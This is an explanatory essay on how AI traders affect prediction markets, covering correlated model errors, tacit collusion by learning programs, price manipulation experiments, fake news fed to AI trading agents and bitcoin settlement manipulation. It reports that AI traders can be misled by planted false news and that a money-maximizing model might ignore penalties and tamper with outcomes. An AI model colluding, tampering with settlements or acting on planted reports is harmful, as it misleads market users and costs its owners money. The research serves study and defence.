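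*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Forecasts are harder to compare than exam answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and because every forecaster faces the same outcome, errors can correlate even when forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happen, two forecasters who pick unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have an error correlation of 0.75. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of shared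 mistakes. Stronger evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so a market made up of them would tend to overprice Yes.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the forecasts themselves. On 113 questions from a Metaculus contest, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers tried the possible combinations of five forecasts from these models, with at most three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from the model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

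Excluding Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, although Grok was only third best on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. These differences are small and have no reported margins of error, and the researchers work for a company that sells forecasts. The models seem to have worked from the same evidence, which would make their forecasts more alike than those of traders who do their own searches. Xu et al. report that giving AI agents different evidence prevents herding, and that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

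Averaging many models' forecasts can work badly. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about Manifold questions without letting them search the web. On the 94 questions that settled after every model's training data ended, their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A formula with learned weights for each model scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the rest, almost regardless of their accuracy. A market has no such formula and rewards profitable traders whether or not they add anything new.

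There is also evidence that combining models helps. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters, combined using learned weights, matched or beat the strongest one. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so the best pairs may have benefited from luck. Adding more models didn't consistently improve the result. Together, these studies suggest that a second, different model is worth having, but that a market can't count on a tenth to add much.

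### When every model reads the same false report

Agreement among traders is harmless, or even useful, if they agree on the truth. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. AI traders running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model received a rough estimate of that value. As these AI traders replaced ones that traded at random, the price followed the true value more closely.

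The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments per round, all saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but now only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

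This was a severe test because every trader saw the comments, which all said to use the lower estimate. No trader had another source of information, whereas a real market would probably attract somebody who did. Still, AI traders on an exchange can easily find the same false article through the same search service.

In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that pairs of more capable models traded more alike, even after accounting for how they responded to the gap between price and value. Sharing a developer made no significant difference. Seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs, so the strength of the trend is uncertain. If it holds, buying models from several companies would diversify a market less than one might hope.

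Using different models can also cause problems. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), prices stayed close to the asset's underlying value in simulated markets made up of a single frontier model. Some other models created bubbles of up to 14.9 times that value, even when they were in the minority. Bubbles in prediction contracts can't grow as large, because a contract never pays more than $1 and has to settle.

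### Uncompetitive prices without an agreement

Trading programs can also keep a price wrong when they all have accurate information. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), several programs receive an asset's true value, another trader buys or sells at random, and a market maker sets one price for everybody based on total orders. A large order from one program moves the price towards the true value, which reduces the profit on every program's order.

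Suppose the price starts at 50 cents and the programs have information that the asset is worth $1. The formulas in Dou and colleagues' model imply that, if each order moves the price at a fixed rate, two competing programs push it to about 83 cents and ten push it to about 95. A perfect cartel of any size would stop at 75 cents and share a larger profit.

In the simulations, each program used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each order size in each situation. It usually chose the size with the highest estimate, occasionally tried one at random, and updated the table based on the result of each trade. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to place smaller orders and earned more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen.

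One mechanism is a price trigger. The programs trade gently as long as the last price move was moderate. If it was sharp, which suggests that somebody placed a large order, they all trade aggressively for a while and profits fall. This works only if there is little random trading, because otherwise the programs can infer too little from the price about what the others did.

The second mechanism is a learning bias, which is stronger when there is more random trading. A program loses heavily if it places a large order just as the random trader pushes the price the same way. It then gives large orders a low rating and rarely tries them again, so the rating stays low even though the loss was bad luck. After a lucky result, the program repeats the order and soon gets ordinary results, which correct the rating. All the programs therefore become too cautious, and each profits from the others' caution.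 Under either mechanism, prices reveal less of the programs' information, and having more programs weakens the effect.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" means a secret agreement, which these programs do not have. That is a fair objection to the word, but the price is just as wrong under any other name. Language models may also learn to collude more easily than older programs did. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments by Fish and colleagues on language models that set prices for competing sellers. It notes that older programs often needed long training before they colluded and that rivals could exploit them, problems that modern models may avoid.

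In a prediction market, whether traders profit from joint restraint depends largely on the trading mechanism. Restraint isn't profitable under the LMSR, because the traders as a group expect to earn most by moving the price all the way to what they believe. There is more scope for it in an order book, where informed programs can buy slowly from uninformed sellers who keep arriving, and market-making programs can all keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. Such wide gaps are worth watching for on Polymarket, because a small number of accounts post most of the standing offers there.

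Other features of prediction markets make restraint less likely. Anyone who notices that a contract is too cheap can buy it. Dou and colleagues' programs faced the same rivals repeatedly, with a new asset each time. Polymarket's five-minute cryptocurrency contracts resemble this, but a question about one election gives programs little chance to learn how the others trade.

### When models read the price and then trade on it

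An AI trader has good reason to look at the market price before forming its own view. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), models predicted which words companies would use on earnings calls, and their forecasts were better calibrated when they took the market price as a starting point and evaluated it. Prices can also be used in training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats them as the best available substitute for true probabilities when it doesn't use actual outcomes. A model trained this way would learn the market's errors along with the accurate information in its prices.

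AI traders can push a price too far by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents and a new article justifies raising the estimate to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. One AI trader reads the article and buys until the price is 60 cents. A second reads the same article, mistakes the 60-cent price for separate evidence, and multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, which gives 69%. A third makes the same mistake and reaches 77%. If each trader honestly trades on its belief and moves the price to its own estimate, the tenth pushes it to 98 cents, although the article justified only 60.

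A model that averages its own estimate with the price doesn't create this spiral. Suppose a mistaken purchase pushes the price to 70 cents, while every trader's own research supports 50%. The next trader sells until the price is 60 cents, the one after that until it is 55, and so on. The error shrinks, but more slowly than if the traders had ignored the price. A manipulated price lasts longer for the same reason. Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved roughly like this in *ForecastGym*.

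Keeping the forecast separate from the price avoids both problems. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) blocks prediction-market sites from its searches. On heavily traded markets, its forecasts were less accurate than the price, but combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the forecasts, was more accurate than using either alone. The combination could improve on the price because the forecasts didn't simply repeat it. *TimeSeek* (2026) likewise found only a partial overlap between the errors of models and markets, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.41. If more models use prices, that overlap will probably grow, making a model's agreement with the market weaker evidence that either is right. These tests use archived prices, which can't respond to a model's trades, so they can't show how strong the feedback between prices and trades is on a live exchange.

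People who consult AI models before forecasting could pass on the models' errors in the same way. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted, but movement towards the actual outcome explained most of the shift, and the remainder was not significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, because the crowd was much more accurate.

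## Can a trader push a thin market to a false price, and does it last?

Some traders want the price to be wrong because they have an outside stake in it, and they may accept losses on their trades to move it. The important questions are then how much it costs to push the price and how soon other traders push it back.

### Who gains from a false price

Political campaigns were the first to be suspected of manipulating prediction markets. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) collects newspaper accusations from the New York election markets of 1880 to 1944 that parties bet on their own candidates to make them look stronger. In 1916, Democrats complained that money was going to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds and sway farmers upstate. *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* (Giberson) describes a more recent candidate for Congress in Massachusetts who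 asked visitors to his website to buy his shares on a play-money market.

A false price can also influence decisions about money or policy. Google, Intel and Microsoft have run internal prediction markets, and a project's sponsor has an interest in a price that makes an on-time launch look likely. The journalist Matt Yglesias argued that polluters might willingly lose money in a market on climate change if the misleading price weakened support for clean energy laws.

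Holders of related assets have a motive too. If a company's shares rise whenever a candidate's odds improve, someone who owns enough of the shares can lose money on the bet and still come out ahead. Newspapers in 1916 carried a charge of this kind against a financial agent with no party ties. (Moving an asset's price to win a bet on that asset is a different scheme, because it changes the outcome of the bet.)

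### What a push costs

Take a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), and suppose the price starts at the true probability q. A manipulator who pushes it to p expects to lose

b [ q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ].

With b = 100 and a true probability of 0.50, the costs are as follows.

| False price | Money staked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $10.54 | $0.50 |
| 0.60 | $22.31 | $2.04 |
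| 0.70 | $51.08 | $8.72 |
| 0.80 | $91.63 | $22.31 |
| 0.90 | $160.94 | $51.08 |

Both amounts scale with b, so the push to 0.55 costs 5 cents on average when b is 10 and $50 when b is 10,000. For small pushes, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the loss. Making a price slightly false therefore costs far less than making it absurd.

In an order book, the cost of pushing the price up depends on the offers a manipulator must buy first. Kalshi's example order book had 5,010 contracts on sale at 74 cents. To raise the lowest selling price above 74 cents, a manipulator would have to buy them all for about $3,700. If the true probability were 70%, it would expect to lose about $200.

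These are the costs of moving the price once. In the LMSR market, a trader who moves the price back from 0.55 to 0.50 expects to gain the same 50 cents that the manipulator expected to lose. If someone does this every hour, holding the price at 0.55 costs the manipulator about $12 a day. But in a market this thin, other traders have only that 50 cents to gain by correcting the price, and if none of them bothers, the manipulator has to push it only once.

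### The argument that manipulators make prices more accurate

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can make prices more accurate on average. In their model, a manipulator has a target price, and its dislike of missing that target grows as the square of the gap between the target and the actual price. The other traders don't know the target, but they know what it is likely to be.

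If everyone expects a campaign to push its candidate's price up by 5 points, they discount a 5-point rise, and the push has no effect. In the model, the manipulator's average target therefore doesn't affect prices. Only the unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading can move the price, and to the other traders this is the same as someone making bad bets at random.

Random bad bets attract people who know better. Hanson and Oprea adapted a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which one informed trader trades alongside others who trade at random. In its simplest version, the informed trader's expected profit is

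σ_v σ_u / 2,

where σ_v is the uncertainty about the asset's value and σ_u is the typical size of the random orders. Doubling the random trading doubles the informed trader's profit. The price stays exactly as accurate, because the informed trader also doubles its orders. If the higher profit then persuades more people to research the question, the price becomes more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

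Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* argues that a particular attempt at manipulation can move the price, as long as other traders suspect that the buyer knows something and underestimate how eager it is to manipulate. But he argues that, averaged over all possible attempts, the possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate. He adds that this isn't "an absolute guarantee", since it rests on assumptions.

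The model assumes that traders are risk-neutral, as an earlier version of the paper states (Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004)). Traders also need enough money to bet against the manipulator, a roughly correct idea of what it wants, and a way to become better informed that costs less than they stand to gain. The last condition is hard to meet in a thin market. The model is meant for low-volume markets, but a 5-point push with b = 100 adds only 50 cents to the reward for research, and few people would research anything for that.

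Laboratory experiments gave the theory some early support. Rhode and Strumpf cite a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter in which manipulators could not reduce the accuracy of prices. The other traders expected biased offers and became choosier about which they accepted. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, describes a second experiment, in which outsiders with no information of their own forecast an asset's value from its market price. Some traders had a stake in those forecasts and tried to manipulate the price. Hanson counts the laboratory results as confirming that manipulators don't hurt accuracy.

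In later laboratory experiments, by contrast, manipulators who had plenty of money and cared only about the price could destroy the market's ability to forecast and mislead the people who relied on it. This is consistent with the theory, which requires informed traders who can afford to bet against the manipulator, but it makes the theory less reassuring.

### Attacks on election markets

On October 15, 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes on TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin. The exchange later confirmed that one investor's trades had caused the fall. A month earlier, another burst of selling had lowered the price by 13 points in 14 minutes.

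Using records of every trade, Rhode and Strumpf found that the effect of the October attack was statistically indistinguishable from zero three minutes after the attack ended. The effect of the September attack took about 45 minutes to reach that point. If the October trader had immediately bought the contracts back, they would have lost over 10% of their investment. But the attack involved only about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, including in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. If the trader wanted publicity, the price's recovery hardly mattered.

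The older New York markets are harder to interpret. Rhode and Strumpf found 46 accusations of manipulation in the newspapers, of which 19 alleged real bets meant to move the odds and the rest alleged sham bets or bluffs. In presidential races, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points around an alleged Democratic attack and fell back sharply two days after it. When they added races for governor and mayor, the price was still above its earlier range five days later. They take this as a sign that manipulation lasted longer in local races, which drew less than 40% as much money as presidential ones. But an accusation doesn't prove manipulation, and some of these price movements may have been responses to real news.

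For a cleaner test, one of the two researchers traded on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign. He made 11 planned trades and used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose the side of each, so the trades carried no information. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume.

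The trades raised prices by about 4% on average in the first half hour. Half of this increase disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve. The effect lasted about a day when he traded late in the campaign, or when he pushed two linked markets at once, as someone with inside information might. When he pushed only one of them, the other barely moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake the push for news.

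Rhode and Strumpf conclude that manipulating a political market for more than a short time is difficult and expensive. That seems right for the markets they studied, but those were among the busiest of their day. Also, 11 trades are too few to rule out a small lasting effect.

### A randomised test in 817 small markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in the first group and down by 5 points in the second, and left the third alone. Each market had at least 10 traders, and the average was 27. No push cost more than 200 units of play money, which traders could buy for $2 or turn into a $2 donation to charity.

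The pushes opened a 10-point gap between the first two groups. Because the assignment was random, any gap that remained was an effect of the pushes. The researchers later repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, with 4-point pushes and no untouched group.

| Time since the push | Gap, play money | Share undone | Gap, real money | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
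| At once | 10.0 points | – | 8.0 points | – |
| 1 day | – | – | 5.9 | 27% |
| 6 days | – | – | 4.6 | 42% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% | – | – |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% | – | – |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% | – | – |

After 60 days, 46 of the play-money markets had settled, and a settled price can't show the effect of a push. In the rest, traders had undone 41% of the distortion, so more than half of it remained two months after a single bet. That bet risked at most $2, and the expected loss was smaller. If the price was correct at 50% before the push, a $2 bet would lose about 10 cents on average.

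Traders undid the pushes faster in some markets than in others. The table shows the share undone after a week.

| Market feature | Markets with more of it | Markets with less | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

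Every difference is in the expected direction, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. These features were not assigned at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the gap remained after a week.

The real-money pushes cost $15.72 on average and $175 at most. They seem to have faded faster than the play-money ones, but this may have little to do with money, because the real-money markets were also more active. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, traders had closed 51% of the gap in the play-money markets and 43% in the real-money ones. The follow-up ended early because Manifold shut down its real-money markets in February 2025.

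These results may be consistent with Rhode and Strumpf's. When a price falls from 54 to 10 with no news, it is clearly wrong, and a busy exchange has many people ready to profit from the error. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their small pushes lasted partly because the new prices were plausible, as a rise from 50 to 55 would be in a market with 27 traders. They also think their experiment understates the danger, because a real manipulator could bet repeatedly in the same market.

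### Why traders don't push the price all the way back

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a false price can survive even when everyone trades sensibly. Each trader is risk-averse and has $100 and a belief about the event. They trade with an automated market maker like Manifold's. After someone pushes the price up, every trader has a reason to hold fewer Yes contracts or more No contracts, and their trades push the price back down.

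In simulations with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, the price recovered only about 40% of a 5-point push. The rest of the push remained because the traders did not want to risk enough money to undo it, not because it had misled them. With 61 traders, the recovery rose to 82%.

The push lasts longer if traders treat the price as evidence. The model gives a trader with an original belief π a new belief of

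λp + (1 − λ)π,

where p is the market price and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the trader learns from it. If λ is 0.4, a trader who believed 50% and sees a price of 55 cents moves to 52%, and so has less reason to sell. The eventual recovery falls from 40% of the push when λ is 0 to 33% at 0.4 and 16% at 0.8. At λ = 1, everyone accepts the new price and none of the push is undone. An outside forecast should make traders rely less on the price, which would explain the faster recovery in markets whose question was also on Metaculus.

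AI traders that look at the price also have a λ. In *ForecastGym*, Gemini 3.8 Flash moved its forecasts about halfway towards the market price, a λ of roughly 0.5. If every trader in the simulated market did this, the market would recover about 30% of a push. The comparison is loose, because nobody was manipulating the prices Gemini saw, and moving towards an honest price is usually sensible.

### How large does a manipulator need to be?

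*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with 100 well-informed bettors and one much richer trader who ignored all evidence and always overvalued the contract. In every round, the 100 bettors received a new, slightly noisy signal of the contract's true value.

The study's formula for where the price settles is simple. Write ρ for the rich trader's share of all the money, W for its fixed valuation and η for the true value. Buying and selling balance at a price m when

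(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0,

which gives an error of m − η = ρ(W − η). A trader with 40% of the money who overvalues the contract by 10 points therefore raises the price by 4 points. In the simulations, the rich trader needed about 40% of the money to cause meaningful error, and the well-informed bettors profited from its mistakes, as Hanson and Oprea would expect.

Smart and colleagues also tested herding, in which bettors shift their own valuations towards the market price. Mild or moderate herding had little effect on how fast the price recovered. Strong herding slowed the recovery, and when bettors relied entirely on the market price, it swung back and forth.

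A 40% share would take a lot of money in a presidential election market. In 2024, one French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and, according to Smart and colleagues, moved the price only temporarily. A large bet is manipulation only if the bettor doesn't believe in it, and outsiders usually can't tell. In a thin market, 40% may be a trivial sum. Rasooly and Rozzi's real-money markets had an average total volume of $176 before the pushes.

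The simulation also makes false prices easier to correct by giving 100 bettors fresh, accurate information every round. In a neglected market, there may be nobody with such information. But the simulation leaves out the correction Hanson and Oprea expect, in which new traders join when they see an obvious error.

### False news aimed at AI traders

A manipulator can also try to get other traders to move the price, for example by spreading false news. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. AI traders may be easier targets than people because they read more sources and many of them respond in the same way.

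*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested a simple stock trader based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, over about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 American stocks. Made-up news changed an average of 62% of its decisions, compared with 14% for text written to give the model new instructions. When a decision changed, the trader committed about $16,000 of its $20,000.

A trader that acts on news should change its mind when it reads something important, so the 62% partly measures normal behaviour. The trader also had to decide immediately, without searching for confirmation. But larger models did not solve the problem. GPT-4o still acted on 93% of the false factual reports, and GPT-5 did no better. How the system was organised mattered more. False news succeeded 74% of the time when several agents debated as equals, and 9% when the system combined their reports through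 a hierarchy.

Other experiments found smaller effects or measured them differently. *TradeTrap* (2025) fed coordinated fake news to two kinds of AI stock trader. The trader that adapted its strategy freely earned less, and its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 4.34 to 3.20. The trader that followed a fixed series of steps was less affected, though its decisions still relied on the false stories. Wang and Saxena cite another experiment in which false information succeeded against an AI bitcoin trader about 27% of the time.

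None of these traders bet on prediction markets. The closest evidence is work cited by Wang and Saxena, in which adding AI-written articles to a collection of news shifted the predictions of AI forecasters that searched it. If the same thing happens on an exchange, a manipulator can make someone else bear the loss from pushing the price. A manipulator who trades the price up from 0.50 to 0.55 expects to lose the 50 cents, but if false news persuades an AI trader to make that trade, the AI trader's owner loses it. The manipulator then needs no money in the market, and can profit by betting against the traders it has misled.

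### Cheap correction against cheap pushing

At $20 an hour, 50 cents pays for 90 seconds of a person's time, too little to check whether a price of 55 cents should be 50. If an AI trader can research the question for 10 cents, correcting the same error becomes worthwhile, and the AI can do this in thousands of small markets at once. This would give markets that lack informed traders the ones that Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on.

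But the AI trader must also be more accurate than the price it is correcting. Suppose the true probability is 50%, a manipulator has pushed the price to 55 cents, and the AI's estimate is typically off by 8 points either way. Moving the price from 55 cents to the true probability would earn 50 cents on average. If the AI moves it to its own estimate instead, it leaves an error that would earn another trader about $1.30 to correct, and the AI loses 80 cents on average. It would do well against a price of 90 cents, where a full correction would earn about $51. Current models forecast about as well as heavily traded markets at best, so they should be much better at correcting absurd prices than small, plausible pushes like Rasooly and Rozzi's.

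A program could instead reverse any sudden price change unexplained by news, without forecasting the event. This would defeat many crude attempts to push the price. But it would also reverse price changes caused by traders who know something that isn't yet public, removing some of the information that makes the market useful.

Automation also makes pushing prices cheaper. Rasooly and Rozzi spent at most about $1,100 in total to push prices in 556 markets, and a program could push them again whenever they began to recover. An AI model could also post a plausible reason with each trade. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that comments alone might move prices, but they didn't test this.

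None of these studies shows which side gains more. The Manifold experiment comes closest, because bots looking for mispriced markets already did a large share of the trading there, and the effects of the pushes still lasted two months. This is good evidence that having bots in a small market is not enough to keep it accurate. But the experiment predates models that can roughly match market prices. The all-AI markets of Begin and colleagues included traders who bet against the truth, but used a small model and test questions with known answers. A better test would repeat the Manifold experiment with current AI traders active in a random half of the markets, and compare how quickly prices recover in each half.

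## When does it pay to change the event or its official record?

A trader who can change the event, or the measurement that records it, controls what the contract pays, which a trader who only pushes its price does not. Other traders can sell when a price is too high, but selling can't correct the reading of a thermometer that somebody has warmed.

### What tampering is worth

Suppose a trader holds n contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens. By interfering, it can raise the probability of a Yes settlement from p0 to p1. Interfering costs c, and with probability d somebody catches the trader, who then suffers a penalty worth F, including any winnings it has to give back. If the trader cares only about money, interference pays when

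n(p1 − p0) > c + dF.

Suppose a trader holds 20,000 contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens. The event has a 5% chance, and $50 of equipment would raise that to 80%. The change would add 20,000 × $0.75, or $15,000, to the contracts' expected value. With a 20% risk of a $40,000 penalty, the expected cost of tampering is $8,050, including the equipment, so the expected gain is $6,950. If the risk of a penalty is 40%, the expected cost rises to $16,050 and tampering no longer pays.

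The condition leaves out what the trader paid for the contracts, because that money is spent whether or not they tamper. But somebody who plans to tamper will prefer cheap contracts on unlikely outcomes. At 5 cents each, $1,000 buys 20,000 contracts, and making the event certain adds $19,000 to their expected value. At 50 cents, the same money buys 2,000 contracts, and certainty adds only $1,000. A large winning bet on an unlikely outcome is therefore a warning sign, though an honest trader with good information would leave the same record.

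The profit from tampering also depends on the trading mechanism. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a trader who can make an event certain earns at most b ln(1/p0), where b sets the market's liquidity and p0 is the starting price. With b = 100, that is about $300 if the price starts at 5 cents and $69 if it starts at 50. Small subsidised markets are therefore cheap to move, but fixing their outcomes earns little. In an order book, the profit is limited by how much other traders are willing to bet on the other side, so a popular market attracts tampering even though its price is hard to move.

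If the trader is an AI, its owner or developer bears the penalty, depending on the law. A model that tries only to increase its account balance may give dF no weight unless its prompt, training or surrounding software gives it a reason to. If it ignores dF, the only remaining condition is that the contracts gain more than the interference costs.

### When the traders also decide the outcome

Employees who bet on whether their company will launch a product on time may also be building it. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) presents a framework for such markets and analyzes how much manipulation to expect in equilibrium and how it affects prices.

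Suppose an employee holds n Yes contracts that pay $1 each if the event happens. The employee can raise the event's probability by an amount a at a cost of ka²/2, so each further point costs more than the last. The expected net gain is na − ka²/2, which is highest at a = n/k. With 100 contracts and k = $1,000, the employee raises the probability by 10 points, spending $5 to add $10 to the expected payout. With twice as many contracts, the employee would raise it by twice as much. A colleague with an equal bet on No has an equal incentive to lower the probability. If both act, their efforts cancel and each has wasted $5.

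If traders foresee the interference, the price includes its effect and may still be a good forecast. But an employee who stands to make $100 from a delay may cause one that costs the company far more.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies an extreme case with two traders, Alice and Bob. Each receives a private signal, 0 or 1, about whatever the market is meant to measure. Alice trades first, and then Bob trades if he turns up. Afterwards each casts a vote of 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. If Bob didn't trade, he votes honestly.

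Once Alice has pushed the price above its starting point of 50 cents, her best vote is 1, whatever her signal was. Bob can then either go along with her, by pushing the price to $1 and voting 1, or oppose her, by returning the price to 50 cents and voting 0. If Alice's trade leaves the price at p, the LMSR pays Bob −b ln p for going along and −b ln 2 − (b/2) ln(p(1 − p)) for opposing. The two payoffs are equal at p = 0.80.

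If Bob is likely to turn up, Alice therefore stops at exactly 80 cents. With b = 100, she makes $47.00 and Bob makes $22.31, for a total of $69.31, which is the most the sponsor can lose. If she pushed the price to 90 cents, Bob would do better by opposing her, and she would lose $51.08. Alice and Bob never have to talk to each other. If Alice expects Bob to have seen a 0, the same plan works in reverse, with a price of 20 cents and two votes of 0.

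Alice's price reveals very little in this equilibrium, because she stops at 80 cents whether she is slightly or very confident about Bob's signal. When Bob trades, the final price matches the payout exactly. The market would therefore look perfectly accurate to someone checking it, even though neither vote may reflect what the voter saw.

Alice's price is more informative when Bob will probably stay away, because she then has to predict his honest vote and sets the price at her real forecast of the average. But the probability that he stays away may have to be very high. In one example, which uses a quadratic scoring rule instead of the logarithmic one, Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob saw a 1, and she forecasts honestly only if he is more than about 95% likely to be absent.

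Chakraborty and Das chose two equally powerful voters as a worst case and excluded large elections, where one vote hardly matters. The model fits a small committee, or a few moderators who can bet on their own rulings.

### Five-minute bets on bitcoin

The best statistical evidence of outcome manipulation comes from a market in which the outcome is a price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied 16,073 Polymarket contracts that traded between February 12 and April 8, 2026. Each contract paid $1 if bitcoin's price after five minutes was at or above its starting price. Chainlink, an outside service that combines prices from many exchanges, supplied the starting and ending prices used to settle the contracts.

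Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if bitcoin rises, and with a few seconds left the price is almost exactly where it started. If the trader buys enough bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, to raise the chance of winning from 50% to 80%, the contracts gain $3,000 in expected value. If the trader then sells the bitcoin at a $500 loss, the scheme still makes $2,500 on average.

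A manipulator can often change the result of a five-minute bitcoin contract on Polymarket with a small push to the price on Binance, because bitcoin's median move over five minutes was just 0.066%, or $66 on a coin worth $100,000. Binance is a much larger market, with $3.15 million of bitcoin changing hands in the median five-minute period, against about 105,000 of the $1 contracts on Polymarket, but the manipulator only has to trade there in the last few seconds.

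Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance before and after the contract's launch. With the contract live, the imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds was about 50% higher, relative to earlier in the same five minutes. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was trading between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, when pushing the price is most likely to decide the bet. In the ten seconds after settlement, the price reversed about a quarter of its last-moment move in these close cases and a tenth in the others. There was no such reversal before the launch.

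A price move that carries no information should reverse, so the reversal supports the charge of manipulation. But most of the average move remained ten seconds later, so some of the late trading was probably a response to real news or ordinary demand.

The researchers then selected the 10% of contracts with the most lopsided final bursts of trading on Binance. The imbalance in each of these bursts was at least 16 times the typical ten-second imbalance in the same period. The table shows how often the less likely side won when such a burst supported it.

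| Favourite's price ten seconds before the close | Underdog won, with a burst in its favour | Underdog won, in other contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 68.3% | 29.1% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 54.3% | 17.7% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 54.4% | 8.7% |
| 90 cents or more | 34.2% | 1.0% |

These figures show that late bursts decided many bets, but not why the traders placed the orders. Any large order against the favourite will sometimes overturn the result, whoever placed it. In the bottom row, 304 bursts went against the favourite and 300 went with it. A manipulator has little reason to support a side that is already above 90 cents, whereas traders who weren't thinking about Polymarket would probably split evenly. Many of the 1,613 contracts that Dai and colleagues label as manipulated may therefore have involved no manipulation.

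They give two reasons to doubt the innocent explanation that the buying on Binance came from a market maker offsetting the risk of contracts it had sold on a rise in bitcoin. When one side is almost certain to win, the contract's value barely responds to bitcoin's price, so there is almost nothing to offset. A market maker would also buy gradually as its exposure built up, but the buying came all at once at the end.

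The most convincing evidence that traders were pushing the price to win these contracts is that the unusual trading on Binance largely vanished after Polymarket changed its settlement rule. On August 7, 2026, a few weeks after the press reported the study's first version, Polymarket stopped settling the contracts on a single reading. From August 14 it used the average price over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. Traders with no interest in Polymarket would have had no reason to change their habits that week. The remaining bursts of trading in the underdog's favor succeeded no more often than those in ordinary contracts.

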